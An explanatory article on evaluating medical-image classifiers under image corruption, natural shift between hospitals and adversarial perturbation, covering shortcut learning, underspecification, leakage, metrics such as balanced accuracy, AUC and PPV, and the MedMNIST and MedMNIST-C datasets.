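# Testing medical-image classifiers on corrupted images: MedMNIST, MedMNIST-C and adversarial training

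## Image corruption, natural shift and adversarial perturbation

A medical-image classifier takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a skin lesion, and returns a probability for each label in a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Developers train classifiers on large sets of labelled images and usually measure their accuracy on new images from the same source. But hospitals produce images that differ from these, for example because a patient moves during the exposure or the hospital uses a different machine. Robustness is how well a classifier keeps giving correct answers when the image changes but the correct label does not. Researchers often measure it by altering test images and counting the new errors.

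### What a classifier learns, and from which images

Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN passes an image through successive layers of small filters and turns the resulting values into probabilities. The filters are made up of adjustable numbers called parameters, often many millions of them. During training, a program shows the network an image, compares the output with the label and computes a loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with more images. The network gets no description of what pneumonia looks like, so it can learn any pattern of pixels that helps to predict the label in the training images, whether or not a radiologist would recognise it.

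Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, describe the usual division of a dataset into training, validation and test sets. The network learns its parameters from the training set. Developers use the validation set, which Zech and colleagues call the tuning set, to choose settings that training does not fit, such as the size of each parameter step. They use the test set only at the end, to get the score they report. Zech and colleagues put 70% of their patients into training, 10% into validation and 20% into testing. They divided the data by patient rather than by image. This matters because two X-rays of the same chest look much alike, so a network trained on one would easily classify the other.

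In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out images from the same source as the training images. Test images produced by a different process are out-of-distribution (OOD).

### One X-ray, changed in three ways

Suppose a classifier correctly labels the X-ray of a patient with pneumonia. If the patient had breathed during the exposure, the edges of the ribs and heart would have been blurred. *Digital radiography reject analysis*, a comparison of two radiology departments in New Zealand, attributes 5.8% of rejected images at one department and 10.5% at the other to patient movement. These figures cover all parts of the body and include only images that staff noticed and discarded. It is harder to know how many milder cases would reach a classifier.

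A program can imitate motion blur on a sharp X-ray by averaging each pixel with its neighbours along a line. A programmed change like this, which leaves the image's correct label unchanged, is called a corruption. A longer line makes the corruption more severe, and severity is usually graded from 1 to 5. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) uses MediMeta-C, a collection of corrupted images that includes chest X-rays and several other kinds of medical image with motion blur at five severities.

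Some corruptions follow the physics of the machine more closely. An X-ray detector counts photons, and if a pixel receives N photons on average, chance makes the count vary by about √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio is also √N. Jiu, Nijjer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation*, simulated the resulting grain by setting the photon count to 1000/s² at severity s, on their own scale, which runs to 10. Doubling the severity then halves the signal-to-noise ratio. Severity 2 leaves 250 photons per pixel and severity 10 leaves only 10, which they treat as a stress test rather than routine practice. They acknowledge that they chose their constants by rule of thumb, without measuring a detector.

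A natural shift is a change in the images that arises in practice, for example when another hospital uses a machine from a different vendor, processes the images with different software or follows another protocol. The patients usually differ as well. In the data of Zech and colleagues, the mean age was 46.9 years at the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and 63.2 at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of X-rays at NIH and 34.2% at Mount Sinai. If a classifier does worse at the second hospital, there are several possible causes. Testing with corruptions is less realistic, but each altered image can be compared with its unaltered original, so any difference between the classifier's two answers comes from the programmed change.

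The last kind of change, an adversarial perturbation, alters only the image file, by a tiny amount computed to make a given model err. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built a classifier for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and attacked it with full access to its parameters. Their program calculated whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, moved all the pixels a small step in that direction, cut back any change beyond a fixed limit, and did this 20 times. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 0%, with an average confidence of 100% in the wrong answers, although a person could not see the alteration. Perturbations computed on a separately trained network of the same design still reduced the classifier's accuracy to 15.1%.

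### Average case and worst case

How often a classifier fails under ordinary changes is a different quantity from whether anyone can make it fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as an average: draw a corruption from a set, apply it to a test image, and record how often the classifier still gives the correct label. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case within a limit. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, write the search for that worst case as

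$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(y,\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, f the classifier and L the loss. δ is a pattern of changes, one for each pixel, and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change. Among all patterns that change no pixel by more than ε, δ* raises the loss most, and the classifier passes only if it classifies x + δ* correctly. A common choice of ε is 4/255. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, this allows every pixel to become up to four steps lighter or darker at the same time. Researchers can't try every pattern, so they approximate the maximum with step-by-step searches like that of Finlayson and colleagues. These searches can miss patterns that cause errors.

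The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose that one in a thousand of the permitted patterns makes the classifier err on a certain X-ray. The classifier is then right 99.9% of the time under random patterns but wrong in the worst case. Finlayson and colleagues note that adversarial patterns are not random and fill only a comparatively small part of the space of possible images, so ordinary noise is unlikely to produce one. A good worst-case result within 4/255 also does not necessarily carry over to blur, since blurring the edge of a rib can change the pixels there by far more than four steps.

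Researchers disagree about which measure of robustness suits a hospital. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that the worst case may represent real medical use poorly, and prefer the probability of a correct answer under a random perturbation of the image. Finlayson and colleagues stress the motive for tampering, since a dishonest clinic would gain from altering borderline images if an insurer required a classifier's confirmation before paying for surgery. A clinic worried about fraud needs to measure the worst case, but the average is more relevant if its concern is how patients' breathing affects the images.

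A classifier's average score across corruptions can depend heavily on how much weight each corruption gets. Hendrycks and Dietterich want the weights to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world, yet their own benchmark weights its 15 corruptions equally. Zhang and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 network on images of colorectal tissue, and it classified 90.68% of the unaltered images correctly. Its probability of a correct answer was 77.03% under changes in colour saturation and 40.20% under motion blur. A laboratory with a steady microscope but variable stains would need different weights from one with consistent stains but an unsteady microscope, and an equally weighted average would suit neither.

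### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC

Accuracy, the obvious score for these comparisons, is misleading when a disease is rare. The table shows invented results for 1,000 X-rays, 12 of which show pneumonia, the same 1.2% as in the NIH data.

| | Classifier answers "pneumonia" | Classifier answers "no pneumonia" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia present | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Pneumonia absent | 99 | 889 | 988 |

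Accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier labels correctly, which here is (9 + 889) / 1,000, or 89.8%. A program that labeled every image "no pneumonia" would score 98.8%.

Balanced accuracy is the share of images the classifier labels correctly in each class, averaged over the classes. Here the shares are 9/12 (75%) and 889/988 (90%), with a mean of 82.5%. The program that always answers "no pneumonia" gets 0% and 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. The same problem arises in real data. In DermaMNIST, a public set of skin-lesion images in seven classes, always naming the largest class gives 67% accuracy, according to *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers* (2026). That strategy's balanced accuracy is one seventh, about 14%. Mouton and colleagues use balanced accuracy throughout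 because their classes are also unequal in size.

Balanced accuracy also stays the same when only the mix of patients changes. If the classifier in the table kept its two success rates at Mount Sinai, where the pneumonia rate was 34.2%, its accuracy would drop to about 85% but its balanced accuracy would stay at 82.5%. However, balanced accuracy is noisier for rare diseases. With 12 cases of pneumonia, one more missed case lowers it by more than four percentage points.

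Neither figure shows which kind of error has increased. In the table, the classifier labels 108 patients as having pneumonia, but only 9 of them have it. *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*, a study of wrist X-rays with scaphoid fractures, found that poorer image quality mainly lowered the proportion of such positive results that were correct. The proportion of fractures that the network detected stayed relatively stable.

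Every count in such a table also depends on a threshold, the probability above which an answer counts as "pneumonia". A lower threshold catches more of the 12 cases but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of diseased patients caught against the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged at every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking. A network that Zech and colleagues trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH patients, which means it ranked three out of four such pairs correctly, and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Jiu and colleagues found that simulated photon noise lowered the AUC for telling pneumothorax from atelectasis (collapsed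 lung tissue) by 0.355, though classification overall was less affected.

Accuracy can stay high even when a classifier gets much worse. As a control for their attacks, Finlayson and colleagues pasted patches of ordinary images onto the chest X-rays. Accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 92.1%, but the AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.539. AUC can also fail to reveal a problem, because it depends only on the order of the probabilities. If a new machine raised them all without changing their order, the AUC would stay the same, but a threshold chosen on the old machine would flag far too many patients.

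### From photographs and digits to medical images

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C, the benchmark on which most later ones are based. It applies 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *MedQ-Deg* (2026), a medical benchmark, credits it with pioneering systematic evaluation. Researchers had already tested networks on noisy and blurred images, and Hendrycks and Dietterich cite several of those experiments. ImageNet-C added a fixed public list of corruptions, so that researchers could not choose ones that favoured a particular model, and a rule against training on the test corruptions.

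Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, did the same for MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They started with 31 corruptions and kept 15 that lowered accuracy, left the digit readable, were plausible in practice and differed from one another. A simple CNN's accuracy fell from 99.22% on the original digits to 91.21% on the corrupted ones. Three networks that others had trained to withstand adversarial perturbations did worse on the corrupted digits, at 79% to 81%, so defending against worst-case perturbations did not improve average accuracy on these images.

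Whether a corruption is out-of-distribution depends on what the model was trained on. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web-scraped image datasets already contain blur, noise and compression, so most ImageNet-C corruptions are not new to models trained on them. A high ImageNet-C score may therefore reflect familiarity with the corruptions more than robustness. This objection is much weaker for a network trained only on clean hospital images.

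A more basic reason for separate medical tests is that ImageNet-C includes snow, frost and fog, which do not affect X-ray images, and omits faults that radiologists know well. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) simulates some of these faults: streaks from metal implants in computed tomography (CT), ghost images in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), and acoustic shadows in ultrasound. Separate groups had built corruption tests for skin images, tissue slides and blood cells, but Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, found that these used different measures and lacked a common setting for comparison. Their own benchmark covers 12 medical datasets, with corruptions chosen for each. For chest X-rays, it includes Gaussian blur, which softens the image equally in all directions, but not the directional blur caused by patient movement.

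## Why accuracy on held-out images can mislead about a new hospital

A hospital thinking of buying a classifier needs to know how accurate it will be on the hospital's own images. That accuracy can be much lower than the in-distribution accuracy, for several reasons that often apply at once.

### Training and test images from one source

When developers shuffle their images before splitting them into training and test sets, nearly every scanner, stain and exposure setting in the test set also appears in the training set, so test accuracy gives almost no information about how the classifier will perform on unfamiliar ones.

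*WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for measuring natural shifts, includes the pathology dataset Camelyon17. It consists of about 450,000 small patches cut from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. The classifier has to recognise patches with tumour tissue at their centre. Half the patches in each set have tumour tissue there, so accuracy is a fair score. The researchers trained a CNN ten times on patches from three of the hospitals. On average, it correctly classified 93.2% of held-out patches from those hospitals, 84.9% of patches from a fourth and 70.3% from a fifth.

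The 93.2% accuracy was measured on 33,560 patches. If the patches were independent, the standard error of one network's accuracy would be √(0.932 × 0.068 / 33,560), or about 0.14 percentage points. A larger test set from the same three hospitals would reduce this error, but it would not bring the measured accuracy closer to the accuracy at the fifth hospital.

To check whether the fifth hospital's slides were simply harder to classify, the *WILDS* researchers moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so a good part of the loss came from the model's unfamiliarity with that hospital's slides. The gap of 22.9 points between the training hospitals and the fifth is probably larger than usual, because the researchers picked that hospital for its visually distinctive patches. The accuracy for the fourth hospital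 is slightly inflated, because they used its patches to decide when to stop training.

Held-out accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing a training method. The CORAL method penalises differences between hospitals in the values the network computes in its last layer. It had the highest average accuracy of four methods at the training hospitals (95.4%) and the lowest at the fifth hospital (59.5%).

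Images from a single hospital can come from more than one "source". In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024), Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of chest X-rays from the same institution. The first set came from 9,860 patients seen between February 2020 and February 2021, and the second from 5,893 patients seen between March 2020 and January 2022. They trained the classifier on part of the first set. Its AUC was 0.76 on held-out patients from that set and 0.67 on the second set.

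### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Zech and colleagues found many such patterns in chest X-rays that differ between hospitals. They trained a CNN to identify the hospital instead of the disease, and it was correct for 99.95% of new X-rays from NIH and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But the network could also identify the hospital from other parts of the image. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to predict NIH with at least 95% certainty.

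Recognising the hospital helps to predict pneumonia when one hospital has a much higher rate of it, as Mount Sinai did. When Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH, its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined AUC can exceed both because it also includes comparisons between patients from different hospitals. In nearly three-quarters of the possible pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. A network can rank all of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

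At a third site, the Indiana University Network for Patient Care, the jointly trained network had an AUC of 0.815. Patients and labelling also differed there, so this drop alone doesn't prove that the network used the shortcut. Zech and colleagues therefore built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals. They trained a network on part of each set and tested it on new patients from the same two hospitals and from Indiana.

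| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, new patients from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the network did about equally well in both tests. As the hospital became more predictive, the held-out AUC rose and the AUC at Indiana fell. Indiana supplied only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its AUCs are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for 0.641 is 0.552 to 0.730), but the gap between the two tests was statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets.

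Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates, 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

In more extreme cases, several teams trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design with 408 COVID-19 X-rays, gathered mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH. Their networks did well on held-out images but lost half their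 predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from one region.

DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks might have relied less on shortcuts, but the drop was no smaller for them. Some Spanish patients might have tested positive without visible signs in the lungs, but the drop remained when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it. They then swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-19 X-ray and a negative one. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million in the negative image and divided them by nearly 280 in the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This was one pair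 of images, so the size of the effect may not be typical, but it is direct evidence that the marker influenced the network's predictions.

A test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the chest, at hospitals that had supplied no training images. If either is related to COVID-19 in the same way at the training and test hospitals, a classifier can use it and pass the external test. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with pneumothorax. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube. That shortcut could work at every hospital and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who need a diagnosis.

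### Models that tie on the held-out images

Training usually involves chance, for example in the starting values of some parameters and the order of the images. If a developer runs the same training program twice, the two networks may do equally well on held-out images but rely on different patterns. Researchers call a training procedure underspecified when the data and the held-out score don't determine which of these networks it will produce.

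*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) tested this on a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The researchers took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on retinal photographs from the United States and India. They did this ten times, changing only the random starting values for the second stage. The ten networks had similar AUCs on 3,712 test photographs. On 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, their AUCs varied more, by more than the smaller sample would easily explain (one-sided p = 0.007). The researchers also compared the calibration of two of the networks. A network is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the patients to whom it gives a 70% probability have the disease. The two networks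 had almost identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

In this situation, a developer who trains one network and reports its held-out score cannot tell whether it is one of the better or worse networks for the new camera. Training ten networks and keeping the one that scores best on the held-out set would not help either, because their scores on it barely differ.

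The same researchers trained ten versions of a classifier for skin conditions and compared their accuracy on different skin types. Accuracy varied more between versions on skin type IV, a medium-brown type on a six-point scale, than it usually would on random groupings of the images (p = 0.03, 798 images). The variation on skin type II was consistent with chance. This evidence was weaker, and the researchers call the results exploratory.

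It is unclear how common the problem is. *WILDS* reports that, across eight of its ten datasets, the results of repeated training runs varied about as much on the original sources as on new ones, with average standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points. It suggests that training on several sources, and choosing models using images from yet another, may have reduced the variation. A developer with images from only one hospital cannot use either method.

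### The same patient in both sets

Unlike the causes described so far, which lower a classifier's accuracy at the new hospital, leakage makes the held-out score too high. It occurs when information about the test images reaches the network during training. In the simplest case, images of the same patient are in both the training and test sets. Zech and colleagues prevented this by dividing their data by patient.

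Held-out accuracy can mislead when frames from the same ultrasound video appear in both the training and test sets. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used 3,119 frames from 195 ultrasound videos to classify lungs as healthy or as showing COVID-19 or another pneumonia. The paper put 80% of the data into training and 20% into testing, but does not state whether it kept all the frames of a video together, which would have prevented this overlap. If the frames were split at random, almost every test frame would have another frame from its video in the training set. A video has 16 frames on average, and the chance that a test frame's 15 companions all landed in the test set too would be 0.2¹⁵, about one in 30 billion. The test would then measure how well the network recognises videos it has already seen.

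The same issue arises with microscope slides. In Camelyon17, the held-out patches behind the 93.2% came from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so part of that score may reflect familiarity with those slides. *WILDS* does not measure how much, but it omits an official in-distribution test set for this dataset because, it argues, nobody in practice would have labels for a random sample of patches from a slide and need predictions for the rest.

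Leakage cannot explain every gap, however. DeGrave and colleagues, like Zech and colleagues, divided their data by patient and still found large drops.

### A different mix of patients

Even a classifier that reads images equally well everywhere can be much less useful where the disease is rare. Doctors care about its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of patients with a positive result who really have the disease. If π is the share of patients with the disease, s the sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the classifier flags) and c the specificity (the share of the others it correctly leaves unflagged), then

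$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)(1-c)}$$

The table shows how a network trained only on Mount Sinai images performed when Zech and colleagues tested it at the other two sites. At each site they set the threshold so that the network flagged at least 95% of patients with pneumonia.

| Test site | Patients' X-rays with pneumonia | AUC | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 34.2% | 0.802 | 43.2% | 48.2% |
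| NIH | 1.2% | 0.717 | 17.5% | 1.4% |
| Indiana | 1.0% | 0.756 | 9.0% | 1.1% |

About half of the positive results were correct at Mount Sinai, but only about one in 90 at Indiana. Most of this fall comes from the rarity of the disease. Had the network kept its Mount Sinai sensitivity and specificity at Indiana, the formula gives a PPV of 1.7%. The lower specificity accounts for the rest. The AUC gives little hint of any of this, since its drop from 0.802 to 0.756 was not statistically significant. (With only 39 cases at Indiana, a real drop of that size would be hard to detect.)

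Patients with the disease can differ between hospitals too. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use when a patient is too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. A classifier trained mainly on very ill patients may miss milder disease. The label can also mean different things at different hospitals. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility, a looser rule than the one used for the other two datasets. Some of the classifier's apparent errors elsewhere may therefore come from different definitions of pneumonia.

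These differences can also raise the classifier's score. Zech and colleagues point out that a model trained and tested on carelessly labelled images could score higher at another hospital if a doctor there had picked out clear examples.

### How often developers test elsewhere

The obvious way to find out whether a model works at a new hospital is external validation, which means testing it on patients and equipment from sites that supplied none of its training data. A 2019 survey covered 516 articles on the diagnosis of medical images by AI, published between January and mid-August 2018, and found external validation in 31 of them, just over 6%. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues cite this survey but give the figure as less than 6% and call the survey a meta-analysis, although it examined study designs and pooled no results.

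That survey defined external validation generously, counting tests on patients from the same hospital in a different period if the study had specified them separately. Even so, none of the 31 studies tested on prospectively collected data from several institutions with patients recruited by criteria set in advance. But many of the 516 studies may only have aimed to show that a technique could work, and the survey describes external validation as excessive for that purpose.

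Later reviews mostly find higher shares, but each covers a single field. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* found external validation in 11 of 35 studies. *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis* found it in 11 of 40, and prospective testing in only one. *Artificial intelligence in spine care* reported external validation in 53% of studies, with performance often lower on the external data. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, which reviews cancer detection in a three-dimensional form of mammography, found external validation in 8 of 13 studies published between 2017 and 2025. Practice may well have improved since 2018, but the reviews chose their studies by different rules, so these percentages can't be read as a trend. *Machine Learning for diagnosis of malignant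 thyroid nodules based on thyroid ultrasound* excluded 184 of the 211 articles assessed in full, mostly because they lacked an external dataset.

Researchers are still trying to fix poor performance at new hospitals. In *MedAdaptAgent*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that adjusts an existing model to a new site. Across 13 transfers of classifiers to new data, the mean AUC was 0.810 without adjustment and 0.837 after adjustment with a few labelled local images, usually 12. The gain was much larger for segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or lesion. Across ten transfers, adjustment with 20 labelled local images raised the mean Dice score (a measure of overlap with the correct outline, from 0 to 1) from 0.483 to 0.774. These averages cover only the new sites, so they show how much local adjustment helped but not how far the models had fallen from their original scores.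 Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that slices from one patient may be in both the adaptation and test sets of their two-dimensional segmentation study, which could inflate the segmentation gain.

It is less clear how much foundation models help. Developers pretrain these large models on very big, general collections of data before adapting them to a task. The best comparison in these studies uses ordinary photographs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* compared a standard network trained on ImageNet with a larger one pretrained on JFT-300M, a much bigger collection. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings, pretraining and greater size together raised accuracy from 25.9% to 52.0%. That was still far below the larger network's 86.2% accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test images. Medical foundation models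 could do better or worse than this, because hospitals differ from each other in other ways than these sets of photographs do.

### Which of these failures a corruption can expose

Corruption tests are best suited to finding classifiers that depend too much on image quality or colour. Earlier research had found that staining differences were the main source of variation between hospitals in Camelyon17. *WILDS* cites work on a variant of the dataset in which training on artificially varied stains closed the accuracy gap. Testing on recoloured held-out patches would probably have given some warning of the drop in accuracy at the fifth hospital. This example doesn't establish how well corruption scores predict accuracy under natural shifts in general.

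Corruptions can also expose some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined four collections of COVID-19 chest X-rays using networks that each tested for one kind of shortcut. If a network could separate the positive from the negative images, the shortcut was present. In COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, both sharpness and contrast predicted the label. The three collections curated by medical professionals had neither shortcut. Blurring a COVIDx image would therefore change the answers of a classifier that relied on sharpness, by removing or reversing that clue. The same blur might leave a metal marker in the corner recognisable, so to find that shortcut a tester has to cover or swap the marker, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

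Corrupted images help only partly with underspecification. The researchers who trained the retinal classifiers also trained 50 copies of an ImageNet network that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. Mean accuracy on clean images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Corrupted images can therefore distinguish networks that score almost the same on clean ones. But a network's accuracy under one corruption was only weakly related to its accuracy under another. The most accurate copy on pixelated images may be mediocre on motion-blurred ones, and it won't necessarily be the best with a new camera.

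If the test set includes patients from the training set, corrupting the test images does not remove this leakage, because a blurred image still shows the same patient. Both the clean and the corrupted scores may then be too high. Checking patient identifiers and searching for near-duplicate images before training can reveal the overlap.

Corrupting the test images also doesn't show how a classifier would handle a different mix of patients. If 34% of the X-rays in a test set show pneumonia, adding noise won't change that percentage or add any mild cases. A hospital with a low pneumonia rate can enter that rate into the formula for PPV to get a first estimate without any new images. But the estimate assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they didn't at Indiana, so the hospital would still need labelled X-rays from its own patients.

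## Choosing the images: the MedMNIST collections

A corruption test needs clean, labelled images to alter. One popular source is MedMNIST, a free collection of medical images in a single small format. Its two main papers had 995 citations by November 2024, according to *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh, 2024).

Yang, Shi and Ni (2020, *MedMNIST Classification Decathlon*) built the first version of MedMNIST from ten existing public datasets. They wanted images that a student without medical training could use, and a quick test for AutoML, software that chooses and tunes a model automatically. Because such software should cope with many tasks without manual adjustment, they put very different tasks into the same file format. They did not aim to measure robustness.

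In *MedMNIST v2*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2023) added two more sets of 2D images and six sets of 3D images, bringing the collection to 708,069 2D images and 9,998 3D images. They state that the collection is not intended for clinical use, because images reduced this much may no longer show the signs of disease.

### From source files to 28 × 28 pixels

The standard MedMNIST image is 28 × 28 pixels, the same size as the handwritten digits in MNIST. The chest X-rays in the collection were originally 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, so each pixel in the small version covers more than 1,300 pixels of the original, and a fine line in the lung can disappear.

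The preparation differs from set to set. Yang and colleagues cropped the retinal images and the children's chest X-rays to the central square before shrinking them. They kept only the middle 200 × 200 pixels of the blood cell images. They describe no such crop for the skin images, which measured 600 × 450 pixels, so squeezing these into a square makes every lesion about a quarter narrower. The abdominal images are slices from CT scans, cropped to a box around one organ.

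Yang and colleagues also simplified some labels. BreastMNIST comes from a set of ultrasound images labelled normal, benign or malignant. They merged the first two classes because they considered three too hard at this resolution.

The MedMNIST team kept the official training, validation and test sets wherever the source had them. If the source had only training and validation sets, they used the validation set for testing and split the training set 9:1 into training and validation. They say they divided the remaining datasets at random by patient, in the ratio 7:1:2, but Abhishek and colleagues later found that at least one dataset did not follow that rule.

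The 3D sets are much smaller, with 1,370 to 1,909 images each. Their tasks are to name abdominal organs, judge whether lung nodules look malignant, detect masses in the adrenal gland, sort rib fractures into three types, find aneurysms in brain vessels, and tell excitatory from inhibitory synapses. All the synapses lie on a single neuron of one rat, so the test for that task doesn't measure how well a classifier works on other animals. MedMNIST-C, the corrupted version of the collection, covers only the twelve 2D sets.

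### The twelve 2D sets

The split sizes and accuracies in the table come from Yang and colleagues. The accuracies are for ResNet-18, a widely used CNN with 18 layers, trained and tested at 28 × 28 pixels. The balance figures come from *Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection* (Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2024).

| Set | Images | Task | Classes | Training / validation / test | Balance, training / test | Accuracy |
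|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Colon tissue under a microscope | Tissue type | 9 | 89,996 / 10,004 / 7,180 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 90.7% |
| ChestMNIST | Chest X-ray | Presence of each of 14 findings | 14 yes/no labels | 78,468 / 11,219 / 22,433 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 94.7% |
| DermaMNIST | Skin, through a dermatoscope | Type of lesion | 7 | 7,007 / 1,003 / 2,005 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 73.5% |
| OCTMNIST | Retina, optical coherence tomography | Diagnosis | 4 | 97,477 / 10,832 / 1,000 | 0.84 / 1.00 | 74.3% |
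| PneumoniaMNIST | Children's chest X-ray | Pneumonia or normal | 2 | 4,708 / 524 / 624 | 0.82 / 0.95 | 85.4% |
| RetinaMNIST | Photograph of the retina | Grade of diabetic retinopathy | 5, in order | 1,080 / 120 / 400 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 52.4% |
| BreastMNIST | Breast ultrasound | Malignant or not | 2 | 546 / 78 / 156 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 86.3% |
| BloodMNIST | Blood cells under a microscope | Cell type | 8 | 11,959 / 1,712 / 3,421 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 95.8% |
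| TissueMNIST | Kidney cells under a microscope | Cell type | 8 | 165,466 / 23,640 / 47,280 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 67.6% |
| OrganAMNIST | Abdominal CT, axial slices | Organ | 11 | 34,581 / 6,491 / 17,778 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 93.5% |
| OrganCMNIST | Abdominal CT, coronal slices | Organ | 11 | 13,000 / 2,392 / 8,268 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 90.0% |
| OrganSMNIST | Abdominal CT, sagittal slices | Organ | 11 | 13,940 / 2,452 / 8,829 | 0.93 / 0.94 | 78.2% |

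Later publications get several of these numbers wrong. Doerrich and colleagues list 11 classes for PathMNIST, which has 9. Some publications give 5,856 as the size of PneumoniaMNIST's training set, but that is the total for its training, validation and test sets. *Combinatorial Network-Based Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Image Analysis* (2026) gives the training, validation and test split as 7:2:1, but the random splits are 7:1:2 and the official splits use other ratios.

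Doerrich and colleagues give slightly smaller numbers for the organ sets, for example 8,216 test images instead of 8,268 for OrganCMNIST. The numbers probably differ because version 2.2 of the collection removed a few blank images from these sets, a change listed in the changelog of its data record, *[MedMNIST+] 18x Standardized Datasets for 2D and 3D Biomedical Image Classification* (2024).

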